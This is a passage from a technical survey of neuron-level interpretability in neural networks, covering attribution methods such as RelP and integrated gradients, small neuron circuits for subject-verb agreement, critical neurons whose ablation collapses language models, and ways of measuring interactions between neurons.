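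Arora and colleagues use a variant called IG-activations, which moves a neuron's activation from its value on a counterfactual sentence to its value on the original. Their formula changes only one neuron, but they report using ten backward passes, which is far too few to treat hundreds of thousands of neurons separately, so the calculation presumably changes many at once. They distinguish this from IG-inputs, which scales the model's input and takes the gradients at the neuron at each step.

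### RelP

Averaging the slope of a simple function doesn't require many steps. If the output is 0 when the input is 0, the average slope between 0 and the current input is the output divided by the input. For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) with a sum of 2, that is 1/2, which gives each input a score of 0.5 without any scaling. Shrikumar and colleagues base their method, DeepLIFT, on such ratios, measured from a chosen reference input.

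Relevance patching (RelP) applies a related idea to transformers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed it from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer before that, and so on back to the input. Arora and colleagues developed the same technique at about the same time and applied it to individual MLP neurons.

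The forward pass runs as usual. For the backward pass, RelP treats certain quantities as constants, so that the gradient passes through a simpler, nearly linear copy of the model. These are the rules for Llama:

| Part of the model | What it computes | Change for the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, the activation function | *x* times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on *x* | Hold the factor fixed |
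| RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector | Each entry divided by the vector's root mean square | Hold the divisor fixed |
| Attention | A weighted sum of information from other tokens | Hold the weights fixed |
| Gated MLP | The product of two signals | Halve the gradient |

The rule for SiLU shows why freezing helps. SiLU reaches its lowest point, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. The ordinary gradient there is 0, so activation times gradient estimates that removing the input has no effect. RelP freezes the sigmoid factor at its current value of about 0.22 and multiplies it by −1.28, which gives −0.28. This matches the real effect of removing the input, because SiLU outputs 0 when its input is 0.

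The halving corrects a double count. If the two signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient for the first signal is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6, and the second signal's score is also 3 × 2 = 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the product. Halving the gradients gives each signal a score of 3, and the total is then 6. Arora and colleagues note that without this correction, credit would double every time it passed back through a gated MLP. They prove that with the rule, the scores add up to the model's output without any averaging over steps.

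A neuron's RelP score is the gradient in this simplified model times the neuron's activation, or times the difference between its activations on two matched sentences. Computing it takes only one backward pass, but the score misses effects that pass through the frozen quantities. For example, if a neuron matters mainly because it changes which tokens a later layer attends to, holding the attention weights fixed removes that effect from its score. This may be one reason Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found smaller improvements for attention outputs than for MLP outputs. The rules also depend on the architecture, so researchers have to choose them again for each kind of model.

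### How well the estimates match real interventions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how closely RelP and attribution patching estimate the effects of real activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the name-completion task that Li and Janson also used. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, for example, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These scores are for the whole output of an MLP at a token, so they do not show how well either method ranks single neurons.

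Attribution patching is more accurate in some other models, and how much more depends on the task. Zhang and Wang measured its average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a share of the range of real effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% for name completion and 53% for factual recall. Adding the second-order term reduced the error to 8% for name completion but only to 51% for factual recall.

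Most of those components were attention heads. For MLP neurons measured after the nonlinearity, as Arora and colleagues measure them, the correction reduced the error by only 2–7%. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that the network responds almost linearly from that point on. If so, gradient estimates should be accurate for neuron circuits, but the improvement could also be small because the remaining error is of a kind this correction can't remove.

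Even a good overall ranking can be wrong about a critical component. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by its real effect on name completion but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of the top 20 by attribution patching would have left this head out. The second-order correction moved the head up to 12th.

Researchers can look for such errors before they discard any components. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate, and for the misplaced head the ratio was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%. About two thirds of the flags were false alarms, but these required only some extra computation. *AtP* (2024)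 proposes patching random subsets of the components that score low in screening, which puts a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. It also finds that components are commonly missed because large positive and negative effects cancel out in the gradient.

For image classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from Cao and colleagues. They chose ten target neurons from ten classes and, for each, drew 500 random sets of between 1 and 50 neurons from the previous layer. They added up the absolute scores in each set, ablated the set, and compared the total score with the loss, measured by the share of the target's original top patches that remained. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both classifiers and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50, but it fell as the sets grew.

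A fall is expected when a set's score is the sum of its neurons' individual scores. If one neuron raises the target's activation and another lowers it, their absolute scores add up even though the effects of removing them may cancel. Neurons that can replace each other have a low total score, but removing them together has a large effect. Cao and colleagues consider the correlations good enough for small circuits. However, random sets mostly contain neurons of little importance, so the test gives limited information about the ranking of the few most important neurons, which determines the circuit.

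They also repeated the test with other scoring methods and averaged the correlations over all set sizes. These included LRP, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient SHAP, which samples gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. Integrated gradients had higher correlations than LRP and SmoothGrad and about the same as Gradient SHAP, and ran faster than SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP. Knockoffs, the statistical method behind NeuCEPT, did poorly. The method compares each neuron with a synthetic copy that has similar statistics but no link to the output. NeuCEPT uses it to select a set of neurons with few false positives, not to rank neurons by the damage their removal does.

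LRP loses to integrated gradients here, even though RelP, which is built on LRP, is meant to improve on them. The choice of networks may explain this. ResNet50 and GoogLeNet use ReLU, and *Not Just a Black Box* shows that LRP reduces to activation times gradient in piecewise-linear networks. If Cao and colleagues used the basic LRP rules, they were comparing integrated gradients with activation times gradient, the simplest estimate. The rules that distinguish RelP deal with smooth activation functions, attention and normalisation by the current input, none of which these classifiers have.

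### Subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B

Arora and colleagues tested how small a circuit these scores could find for a simple piece of grammar. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They used four sentence templates:

| Template | Sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
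| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence is paired with a counterfactual in which the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse. The behaviour is the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms. For each template, every neuron was scored on 300 sentence pairs, and the *k* highest-scoring neurons were kept as the circuit and tested on 40 other pairs.

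The test replaces all neurons outside the circuit with their means and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If $m(M)$ is the gap in the full model, $m(C)$ the gap with only the circuit working and $m(\emptyset)$ the gap with every neuron ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves everything else working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

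With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations (the neurons before the down projection) were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs (the coordinates after it), with similar results. The activations' scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. High-scoring activations also occurred throughout the model, while high-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

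RelP reduced the circuits further, to about 200 neurons out of 459,000 at each token, with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. It did better than integrated gradients for almost every type of unit tested, and used one backward pass instead of ten. The final tests all ran on the original model, so the result does not depend on the simplified copy being accurate.

Many of the neurons also have a plausible role in the task. In a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and related to whether the noun was plural. Those at "cars", just before the verb, were in late layers and related to the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages. It has separate automatic labels for positive and negative activations. Its activations on the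 plural nouns were positive, but the label for positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and the label for negative activations is the one that refers to a plural suffix.

The 200 neurons do not perform the task on their own. The candidates for the circuit were all MLP neurons, so attention still worked normally in these tests and could carry information about whether the subject was singular or plural from one token to another. The held-out sentences also followed the same templates as the ones used to choose the neurons. Unlike ordinary text, where the subject can be anywhere, these templates always put the same kind of word in the same position, so a neuron's score can be averaged at a given token.

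Arora and colleagues relaxed one of these conditions by scoring neurons without the counterfactual sentences, using zero as the baseline for each activation. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still beat integrated gradients. However, the sentences came from the same four templates, and the task was still to choose between two known verbs. The experiment does not show that a few hundred neurons are enough for open-ended writing, or even for agreement in natural text.

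RelP's advantage also varies with the size of the units. On the *MIB* benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 in Llama 3.1 for both RelP and plain attribution patching.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The same experiment compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because they expected neuron circuits to be too large. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits with integrated gradients, but this difference disappeared with RelP. Arora and colleagues ran similar comparisons on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using integrated gradients, and MLP activations again came close to the features. In the smaller model, using autoencoders with about four times as many features made no significant difference.

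The comparison was fairly generous to the autoencoders. Because their reconstructions are imperfect, the evaluation allowed a feature circuit to include the reconstruction error as an extra unit whenever the error's score was high enough. That error mixes together everything the features fail to capture, and nobody can assign it a concept. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the errors from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, severely disrupted the model. Neurons have no reconstruction error, since they are the values the model computes with.

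The results seem to point the other way for Pythia-70M, where about 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Part of the reason may be that earlier comparisons, according to Arora and colleagues, used the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Those units gave circuits 100 times larger in Llama. Pythia-70M also has less than a hundredth of Llama's parameters and no gated MLPs. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have allowed newer models to represent more features while keeping each one on a few neurons. If so, neuron circuits may be small in recent models and large in the older ones on which researchers first rejected them.

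## Critical neurons that serve no particular concept

A high ablation score shows that one behaviour depends on a neuron, but other behaviours may depend on it just as much. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model recalls that Paris is the capital of France, and finds three neurons that, when ablated together, leave the model almost unable to give the answer. If the same ablation also stops the model from adding 2 and 2, it is very weak evidence that these neurons are the core of a circuit for capital cities.

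*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes three such neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. After two of them were ablated, "Paris" was still the model's top answer, with a probability of 0.46. Ablating all three reduced that probability to 0.000005 and left "Paris" ranked below more than 30,000 other tokens. The model then answered questions about Shakespeare, arithmetic, Brazil and the planets each with a long row of backslashes.

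### Collapse in language models

Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model's general command of language. They measured that command with perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

Their search starts with a single 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They add random noise to the model's input 100 times and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average. Then they set the neurons to zero one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

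In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Three were enough in Qwen2.5-72B, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 22,000. Qwen2.5-32B needed 45, and its perplexity rose only from 7 to 101. The counts depend on the tenfold threshold. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise, the search in Qwen2.5-32B had not succeeded after 1,000 neurons.

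In three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven benchmarks fell to zero. Some of these tests were lenient. The coding test, for example, checked only whether an answer contained something that looked like code, so a score of zero means the model no longer produced usable text. The search also found the same critical neurons whichever passage it used, including passages in French, German, Chinese and Spanish.

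The collapse came suddenly. In two smaller models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues ablated every possible subset of the four:

| Critical neurons ablated | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

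In the 1B model, ablating the four neurons one at a time raised perplexity by a total of about 1.6, while ablating all four together raised it by about 1.6 million. Each neuron would still stand out if neurons were ranked by how much ablating each one raises perplexity, because ablating ten random neurons from another part of the MLP raised it by only 0.002 on average. In the 3B model, however, ablating one of the four slightly lowered perplexity, so such a ranking would probably miss it.

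The random controls support the claim that these neurons are unusual, but the controls have some gaps. In the 70-billion-parameter models, perplexity rose only gradually as Qin and colleagues ablated up to 1,000 random neurons. In the smaller models, the random neurons came from different components than most of the critical neurons, so the effect of ablating random neurons from the same component is unknown. Ablating 1,000 random neurons in the 1B model gave a mean perplexity of 113 with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 draws, so some draws must have done far more damage than others, perhaps because they included a neuron critical to the whole model.

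Most of the critical units are in the down projection, and they appear to be the outputs of that matrix, not the hidden neurons that feed into it. Qin and colleagues also count far more units as neurons. Their figures imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, roughly 500 times its number of hidden MLP neurons, so their fractions (such as 3 neurons in 1.1 billion) do not apply to neuron circuits.

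### The same four neurons for every object

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search in two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b. Both have about 7 billion parameters and pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. The researchers ranked neurons on 300 photographs from each of ten classes, including dogs, cars and apples, and tested the ablations on another 100 photographs per class.

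Ablating four down-projection outputs caused LLaVA to collapse. Two are in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of the language model's 32 layers, counting from zero. On photographs of cars, perplexity rose from 2.3 to about 15,300. The four were the same for all ten classes, so a researcher who ranked neurons by the damage to descriptions of dogs could easily mistake them for dog neurons.

Lu and colleagues also caused collapse by ablating five units in the gate. The gate is one of the two signals that LLaVA multiplies to get each hidden neuron's activation. If its activation function is SiLU, as in Llama, a gate value of zero makes the product zero, so this amounts to ablating five MLP neurons. Three were in layer 1 and two in layer 30, again for every class.

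InstructBLIP was much harder to break: it took ablating between 1,000 and 14,400 outputs of the down projection, depending on the class. Part of the difference may come from the ranking, since Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the smallest set. They report that ablating equally many random neurons had a negligible effect in both models, but give no figures.

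Damage to LLaVA's image encoder had a different effect. Lu and colleagues had to ablate 17–30% of the encoder's neurons before the descriptions stopped matching the photographs, and even then perplexity rose no more than about fourfold. The model could still write fluently, but it described the wrong things. A single score for "describes the dog correctly" would have fallen whether the model had lost vision or language, but they could tell the two apart because they measured both fluency and the match between text and image.

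### Massive activations and super weights

The likely explanation is massive activations, which researchers discovered in 2024. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as extreme, nearly constant values in a few entries of a transformer's token vectors. They occur at fixed positions in the vector, mostly on the first token or on delimiters such as punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that they are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal activations.

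These neurons matter because of RMSNorm, the step that divides a token's vector by its root mean square. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1. Its root mean square is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. If one entry grows to 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 15.7 and every other entry shrinks to about 0.06. The next step then receives almost the same vector whatever the token was.

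*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* links these near-constant vectors to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention without contributing much information. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to look up still has to attend to something, and attending to a sink does no harm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* summarises work reporting that massive activations do not form if the architecture includes explicit bias terms that serve the same purpose. Massive activations are part of how the network processes any text and are not connected to a concept such as "dog".

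Related work from about the same time found "super weights", which are single weights in the down projection whose removal can severely damage a model. Each weight in that matrix connects one hidden neuron to one entry of the output, so a large weight from a very active neuron could create a massive activation by itself.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single entry in the input to one MLP. Once that entry passes a certain level, the MLP's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of the down projection that already have the extreme pattern. The same paper argues that another explanation from 2026 holds for only a few models, so the mechanism is not settled. Attention sinks may not need massive activations, since *The Life Cycle of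 a Massive Activation* describes a change to the model that suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

Several details of the collapse studies fit this account. Massive activations occur only in the intermediate layers, so something has to create them near the beginning of the network and remove them near the end, and LLaVA's critical neurons are in layers 1 and 30. Qin and colleagues also rescaled the critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B instead of ablating them. Halving their activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, and reversing their sign raised it to 26, but setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. An enormous activation is still very large after halving, and reversing its sign doesn't change its size, so the results suggest that size matters most.

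The connection with attention sinks remains an inference. Qin and colleagues leave it to future work, and Lu and colleagues instead propose that the ablation disrupts the structure of the down projection. Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not outliers of scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors, but a neuron can have a huge activation without any rounding error. A more direct test would check whether the critical neurons write to the entries of the vector that hold the massive activations.

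Zero ablation also exaggerates the importance of such neurons. A Llama 3 model chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so guessing evenly with no information would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The ablated 1B model reached 1.6 million, so much of the damage must be what Li and Janson call spoofing rather than lost information.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried ablation on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and removed one of its 3,510 transistors at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start each of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

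Removing any one of 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary for only one game, so one might call them, for example, "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which add binary digits, and a game fails if its program happens to depend on the missing part. The pattern would probably not hold for other games. They suggest the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, because each game uses many operations at once.

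The same error is possible in a neural network. If ablating a neuron impairs recognition of bees but not of two other classes, those two classes may just be poor controls. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by isolating a behaviour more cleanly than a video game allows, for example with matched sentences like those in the subject-verb tests.

The comparison is limited by two differences between neural networks and the 6502. First, the 6502 has only one type of transistor, and what a transistor contributes depends on where the designers put it. Training gives each neuron its own incoming weights, so a neuron can respond selectively to curves or plural nouns, and researchers can check this from its activations and weights. "Curve neuron" can therefore be an accurate description, unlike "Donkey Kong transistor". Second, neural networks tolerate single lesions far better. About 44% of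 the transistors were essential to every game, while ablating a single neuron usually does almost nothing. Single lesions in a network are therefore more likely to miss components that have substitutes.

### Subtracting the general damage

A simple remedy is to measure the same ablation on behaviours that should not need the concept. If $D_t(A)$ is the share of the target behaviour lost when neuron $A$ is ablated, and $D_1(A), \dots, D_n(A)$ are the shares lost on $n$ control behaviours, the adjusted score is

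$$S(A) = D_t(A) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(A)$$

Suppose ablating one neuron removes 90% of a classifier's accuracy on bees and an average of 88% on other classes. Its adjusted score is the difference, 2 points. If ablating a second neuron removes 30% on bees and 2% elsewhere, that neuron scores 28 points and moves ahead of the first.

An average over many classes can hide a large loss in one of them, as with Zhou and colleagues' bed neuron. If the second neuron also helped the network recognize wasps, the adjusted score would barely change, so researchers should also check the largest control loss.

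The choice of controls also affects the result. If the controls are too different from the target, neurons for general skills remain after the subtraction. A bee circuit tested only against buildings, for example, may contain neurons that respond to any insect. If the controls are too similar to the target, the subtraction removes neurons that the target uses. A neuron for plural nouns may help the model choose both verbs and pronouns. Subtracting the damage to pronouns would then lower the neuron's score for verbs, even though it carries the concept.

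Subtraction fails once the model has collapsed, because every behaviour then scores near its worst and the difference is close to zero whether or not the neuron also carries the concept. Smaller interventions, such as reducing the activation by a fifth, may still show a difference. Researchers also need to test the shortlist as a set, as in specificity tests for whole circuits, because removing Qin and colleagues' neurons did little damage until all of them were gone.

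Ghorbani and Zou use a stricter version, excluding the neurons that contribute most to overall accuracy. This removes general-purpose neurons without requiring a choice of control classes, but it also removes any neuron that matters both to the target class and to the network as a whole.

### Excluding neurons that are always active

Some neurons are active on every input. If their activations hardly vary, mean ablation gives them low scores, while zero ablation includes their whole constant contribution in the score. With massive activations, mean ablation needs a separate mean for each token position. For example, an activation of 1,000 on the first token and 0 on the next 99 has an overall mean of 10, which is wrong at every position.

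Arora and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions about state capitals. They had no matched sentences for this task, so they scored each neuron against a baseline of zero. Twelve neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand, reasoning that neurons that are always activated do not seem to provide useful information about the task. Each of the twelve is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 23, so they may not be the same kind of neuron as those behind the collapses, which are mostly in the outer layers. Shilov and colleagues' neuron groups also include some that are always on.

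Removing the twelve makes the circuits easier to read, but they no longer include everything the behaviour depends on. If a researcher later ablates everything outside a circuit, the result will depend on whether the twelve are left intact, so the researcher needs to report that choice. A neuron can also be always active and still informative. For example, a neuron whose activation is 8 after plural nouns and 5 after singular ones distinguishes the two perfectly.

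Choosing the neurons to exclude by hand is also a problem because another team could choose different ones, and the list does not apply to any other model. A fixed rule would be easier to defend. For example, a researcher could exclude neurons whose activation at a given token position hardly varies between inputs, set the cut-off before looking at the circuit, and report results with and without those neurons.

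Elsewhere in the same paper, Arora and colleagues use a method that needs no such list. They gave the model 10,000 addition problems and calculated, for each neuron, the probability that its attribution score is higher on a random sum with a certain last digit than on a random sum without it. A neuron that contributes equally to every sum gets 0.5, however large its contribution. One neuron in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1.

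This comparison filters out neurons that support all addition equally, along with those that support all language. It is suited to finding the neurons that distinguish one answer from another. Studying how the model adds at all would require controls from outside arithmetic.

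## Measuring how pairs of neurons interact

To connect a short list of critical neurons into a circuit, a researcher needs to measure how pairs of neurons interact. The literature uses "interaction" for two different measurements. The first, directed influence, is how much an earlier neuron changes the activation of a later one, and it becomes an edge in the circuit. The second, the interaction term, compares the damage from ablating both neurons with the damage from ablating each alone. It has no direction, and the two neurons can be anywhere in the network.

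Both numbers are needed. Two neurons in the same layer don't influence each other, because neither receives the other's output. But they may supply the same signal to a later layer, and then ablating both does far more damage than the two single ablations combined.

### Influence of one neuron on another

The most direct way to measure influence is to ablate the earlier neuron (the source) and record what happens to the later one (the target). Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, do this in image classifiers. They give the network an image, set one source neuron to zero and measure how far the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They then replace negative values with zero and divide by the total. If $a_t$ is the target's normal activation and $a_t^{\setminus s}$ is its activation with source $s$ at zero, the Neuron Sensitivity Score is

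$$S_{s \to t} = \frac{\max(0,\; a_t - a_t^{\setminus s})}{\sum_{u} \max(0,\; a_u - a_u^{\setminus s})}$$

where the sum appears to cover all the neurons $u$ in the next layer.

Suppose zeroing a source lowers one target from 5 to 2, lowers another from 4 to 3 and raises a third from 1 to 5. The drops are 3, 1 and −4. Clipping changes the −4 to 0, and dividing each drop by the total gives scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Because the scores are shares of the total, a source that lowered the first two targets by only 0.03 and 0.01 would get the same scores. Kwon and colleagues also require a minimum Semantic Flow Score, which measures whether the two neurons respond to the same images, before they draw an edge.

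They clip negative values to keep only "positively correlated relationships", so the circuit has no inhibitory edges. In the example, this discards the largest effect, the source's inhibition of the third target. In the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues traced by hand, the pathways for heads facing left and right inhibit each other, but with clipped scores they would look unrelated. Clipping can also hide an excitatory effect. If a source inhibits a neuron that inhibits the target, ablating the source lowers the target's activation, but neither edge on that route appears because both are negative.

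NeurFlow keeps the sign. Cao and colleagues take the integrated-gradients score $T(a, s)$ of an earlier neuron $s$ for a target $a$ and divide it by the sum of the absolute scores of the target's core concept neurons $\mathbb{S}_a$:

$$w(a, s) = \frac{T(a, s)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathbb{S}_a} |T(a, s')|}$$

If three core concept neurons have scores of 6, 3 and −1, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. Cao and colleagues calculate a separate weight for each cluster of the target's top patches, so two neurons can have several edges between them. For example, an earlier neuron could raise a polysemantic target's activation on petals but have no effect on its activation on wings.

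A weight of 0.6 in NeurFlow is not comparable to a score of 0.6 in Granular Concept Circuits. In NeurFlow, Cao and colleagues divide one target's score among its sources, while in Granular Concept Circuits, Kwon and colleagues divide one source's effect among its targets. The absolute values of a target's NeurFlow weights also sum to 1, even when the core concept neurons account for little of its activation.

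Even a signed score will miss most inhibition if researchers measure it only on the inputs that activate the target most. For example, a neuron that stops a petal detector from responding to faces is probably inactive on the detector's top patches, since otherwise those patches would not have ranked so high. Its score on them would then be zero. To find such a neuron, researchers would have to include images that don't activate the target and check whether ablating any neuron makes the target respond.

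### Attribution flow

The edges that Arora and colleagues use for language models combine two things: how much the source contributes to the target, and how much the target contributes to the output. Let $R_{s \to t}$ be the source's RelP score for the target, $a_t$ the target's activation and $R_t$ the target's RelP score for the output. The attribution flow along the edge is

$$\mathrm{Flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{R_{s \to t}}{a_t}\, R_t$$

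Suppose the target's activation is 8, the source contributes 2 of that, and the target contributes 4 to the output. The source accounts for a quarter of the target's activation, so the flow is a quarter of 4, or 1.

The sign of a flow describes the effect on the output, unlike the sign of a weight in NeurFlow. Suppose the target has an activation of 8 and a score of −4, meaning it works against the correct verb, and the source reduces the target's activation by 2. The flow is (−2/8) × (−4) = +1, which is positive because the source helps the correct verb by inhibiting the target. The corresponding weight in NeurFlow would be negative.

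### Direct and total effects

An earlier neuron can affect a later one both directly and through neurons in between. Suppose neuron A in layer 3 directly adds 2 to the activation of neuron C in layer 9. A also raises the activation of neuron B in layer 6, which adds another 3 to C. A's direct effect on C is 2, and its total effect is 5.

Ablating A and running the rest of the network as usual measures A's total effect, because B changes too. Measuring the direct effect requires also holding B at its original value. The difference is small for methods that compare only adjacent layers. But in a transformer, every layer adds to the same running vector, so an MLP neuron can affect any later layer directly.

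If B is also a node in the circuit, the edge from A to C should show the direct effect. If it showed the total effect, the 3 units that pass through B would be counted twice, on that edge and on the path from A through B to C. The total effect is appropriate for predicting what would happen to C if A stopped working.

RelP can estimate either direct or total effects. To get direct effects, Arora and colleagues block the gradient at every MLP between the source and the target. Without the block, the gradient also passes through neurons in those MLPs and gives the total effect. Their "direct" effects still include routes through attention, so a neuron at the word "secretaries" can have a direct effect on one at "cars".

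Arora and colleagues compared three kinds of edge on the subject-verb sentences: RelP with direct effects, RelP with total effects, and integrated gradients with ten steps. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible edges for each sentence. They kept the edges with the largest flows and dropped any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. RelP with direct effects did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of 500,000. The 10% figure would be right for a million ordered pairs, but half of those run backwards from a later neuron to an earlier one.

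The result supports using direct effects, but it is weak evidence for any single edge. The evaluation, as Arora and colleagues describe it, replaces excluded neurons' activations with their means and does not cut individual edges between the remaining neurons. An edge therefore affects the result only if deleting it leaves a neuron with no inputs or no outputs. With 100,000 edges among at most 1,000 neurons, the average neuron has at least 100 inputs and 100 outputs, so many edges could be wrong without changing the measured faithfulness. A stricter test would cut one edge at a time by recomputing the target neuron as if the source neuron were ablated, while every other neuron still received the source's normal activation. A diagram with 100,000 edges would also be unreadable, so any published drawing must omit nearly all of them.

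### The interaction term

Let $D(i)$ be the damage to a behaviour from ablating neuron $i$, and $D(i,j)$ the damage from ablating $i$ and $j$ together. The interaction term is

$$I(i,j) = D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j)$$

The table gives its value for three simple ways of combining two neurons. Both neurons have an activation of 1, and ablation sets them to 0.

| How the neurons combine | Output | *D*(*i*) | *D*(*j*) | *D*(*i*,*j*) | *I*(*i*,*j*) |
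|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| They back each other up | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The term is positive when the neurons are backups for each other, because ablating one has no visible effect until the other is ablated too. The saturated sum min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) from the discussion of integrated gradients gives the same +1. The term is negative when both neurons are needed, because ablating the first already destroys the behaviour and ablating the second does no further damage.

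The interaction term also depends on the scale used to measure damage. Suppose a model's score for "are" is 4 higher than its score for "is", and each of two neurons contributes 3 to that gap. Ablating one neuron leaves a gap of 1 and ablating both leaves −2, so the damage is 3 for each neuron alone and 6 for both, and the interaction term is 0. If the model can choose only between those two words, the probability of "are" is 0.98 with both neurons intact, 0.73 with one ablated and 0.12 with both ablated. Measured as lost probability, the damage is 0.25 for each neuron alone and 0.86 for both, so the interaction term is +0.36 and the same two neurons look like backups.

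Researchers can guard against this by checking whether the interaction remains after a change of scale. It does for the four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity exaggerates joint effects because it is the exponential of the training loss. But the interaction also appears in the loss itself: ablating the four neurons separately adds a total of about 0.09, while ablating them together adds 11.4.

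### Opposite uses of "synergy" and "redundancy"

In ordinary language, two neurons are redundant if either can replace the other, and they have synergy if they achieve something together that neither achieves alone. In the table, +1 would mean redundancy and −1 would mean synergy. Papers that measure interactions often swap the two terms.

Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, measure what they call pairwise ablation synergy. If $\ell$ is the model's normal score on an input and $\ell_{-S}$ is its score with the neurons in $S$ ablated, their formula is

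$$\phi(i,j) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{-\{i,j\}} - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell\,\big]$$

If damage is defined as the drop in the score, this equals $D(i,j) - D(i) - D(j)$. Chowdhury and colleagues call positive values synergy and negative values redundancy, so a pair of perfect backups would count as synergy. In their appendix, they give a second formula without the leading minus sign, which flips the sign of every value. They still describe a positive value as meaning that ablating both neurons together does more harm than the two separate ablations added together, but under that formula it means less harm.

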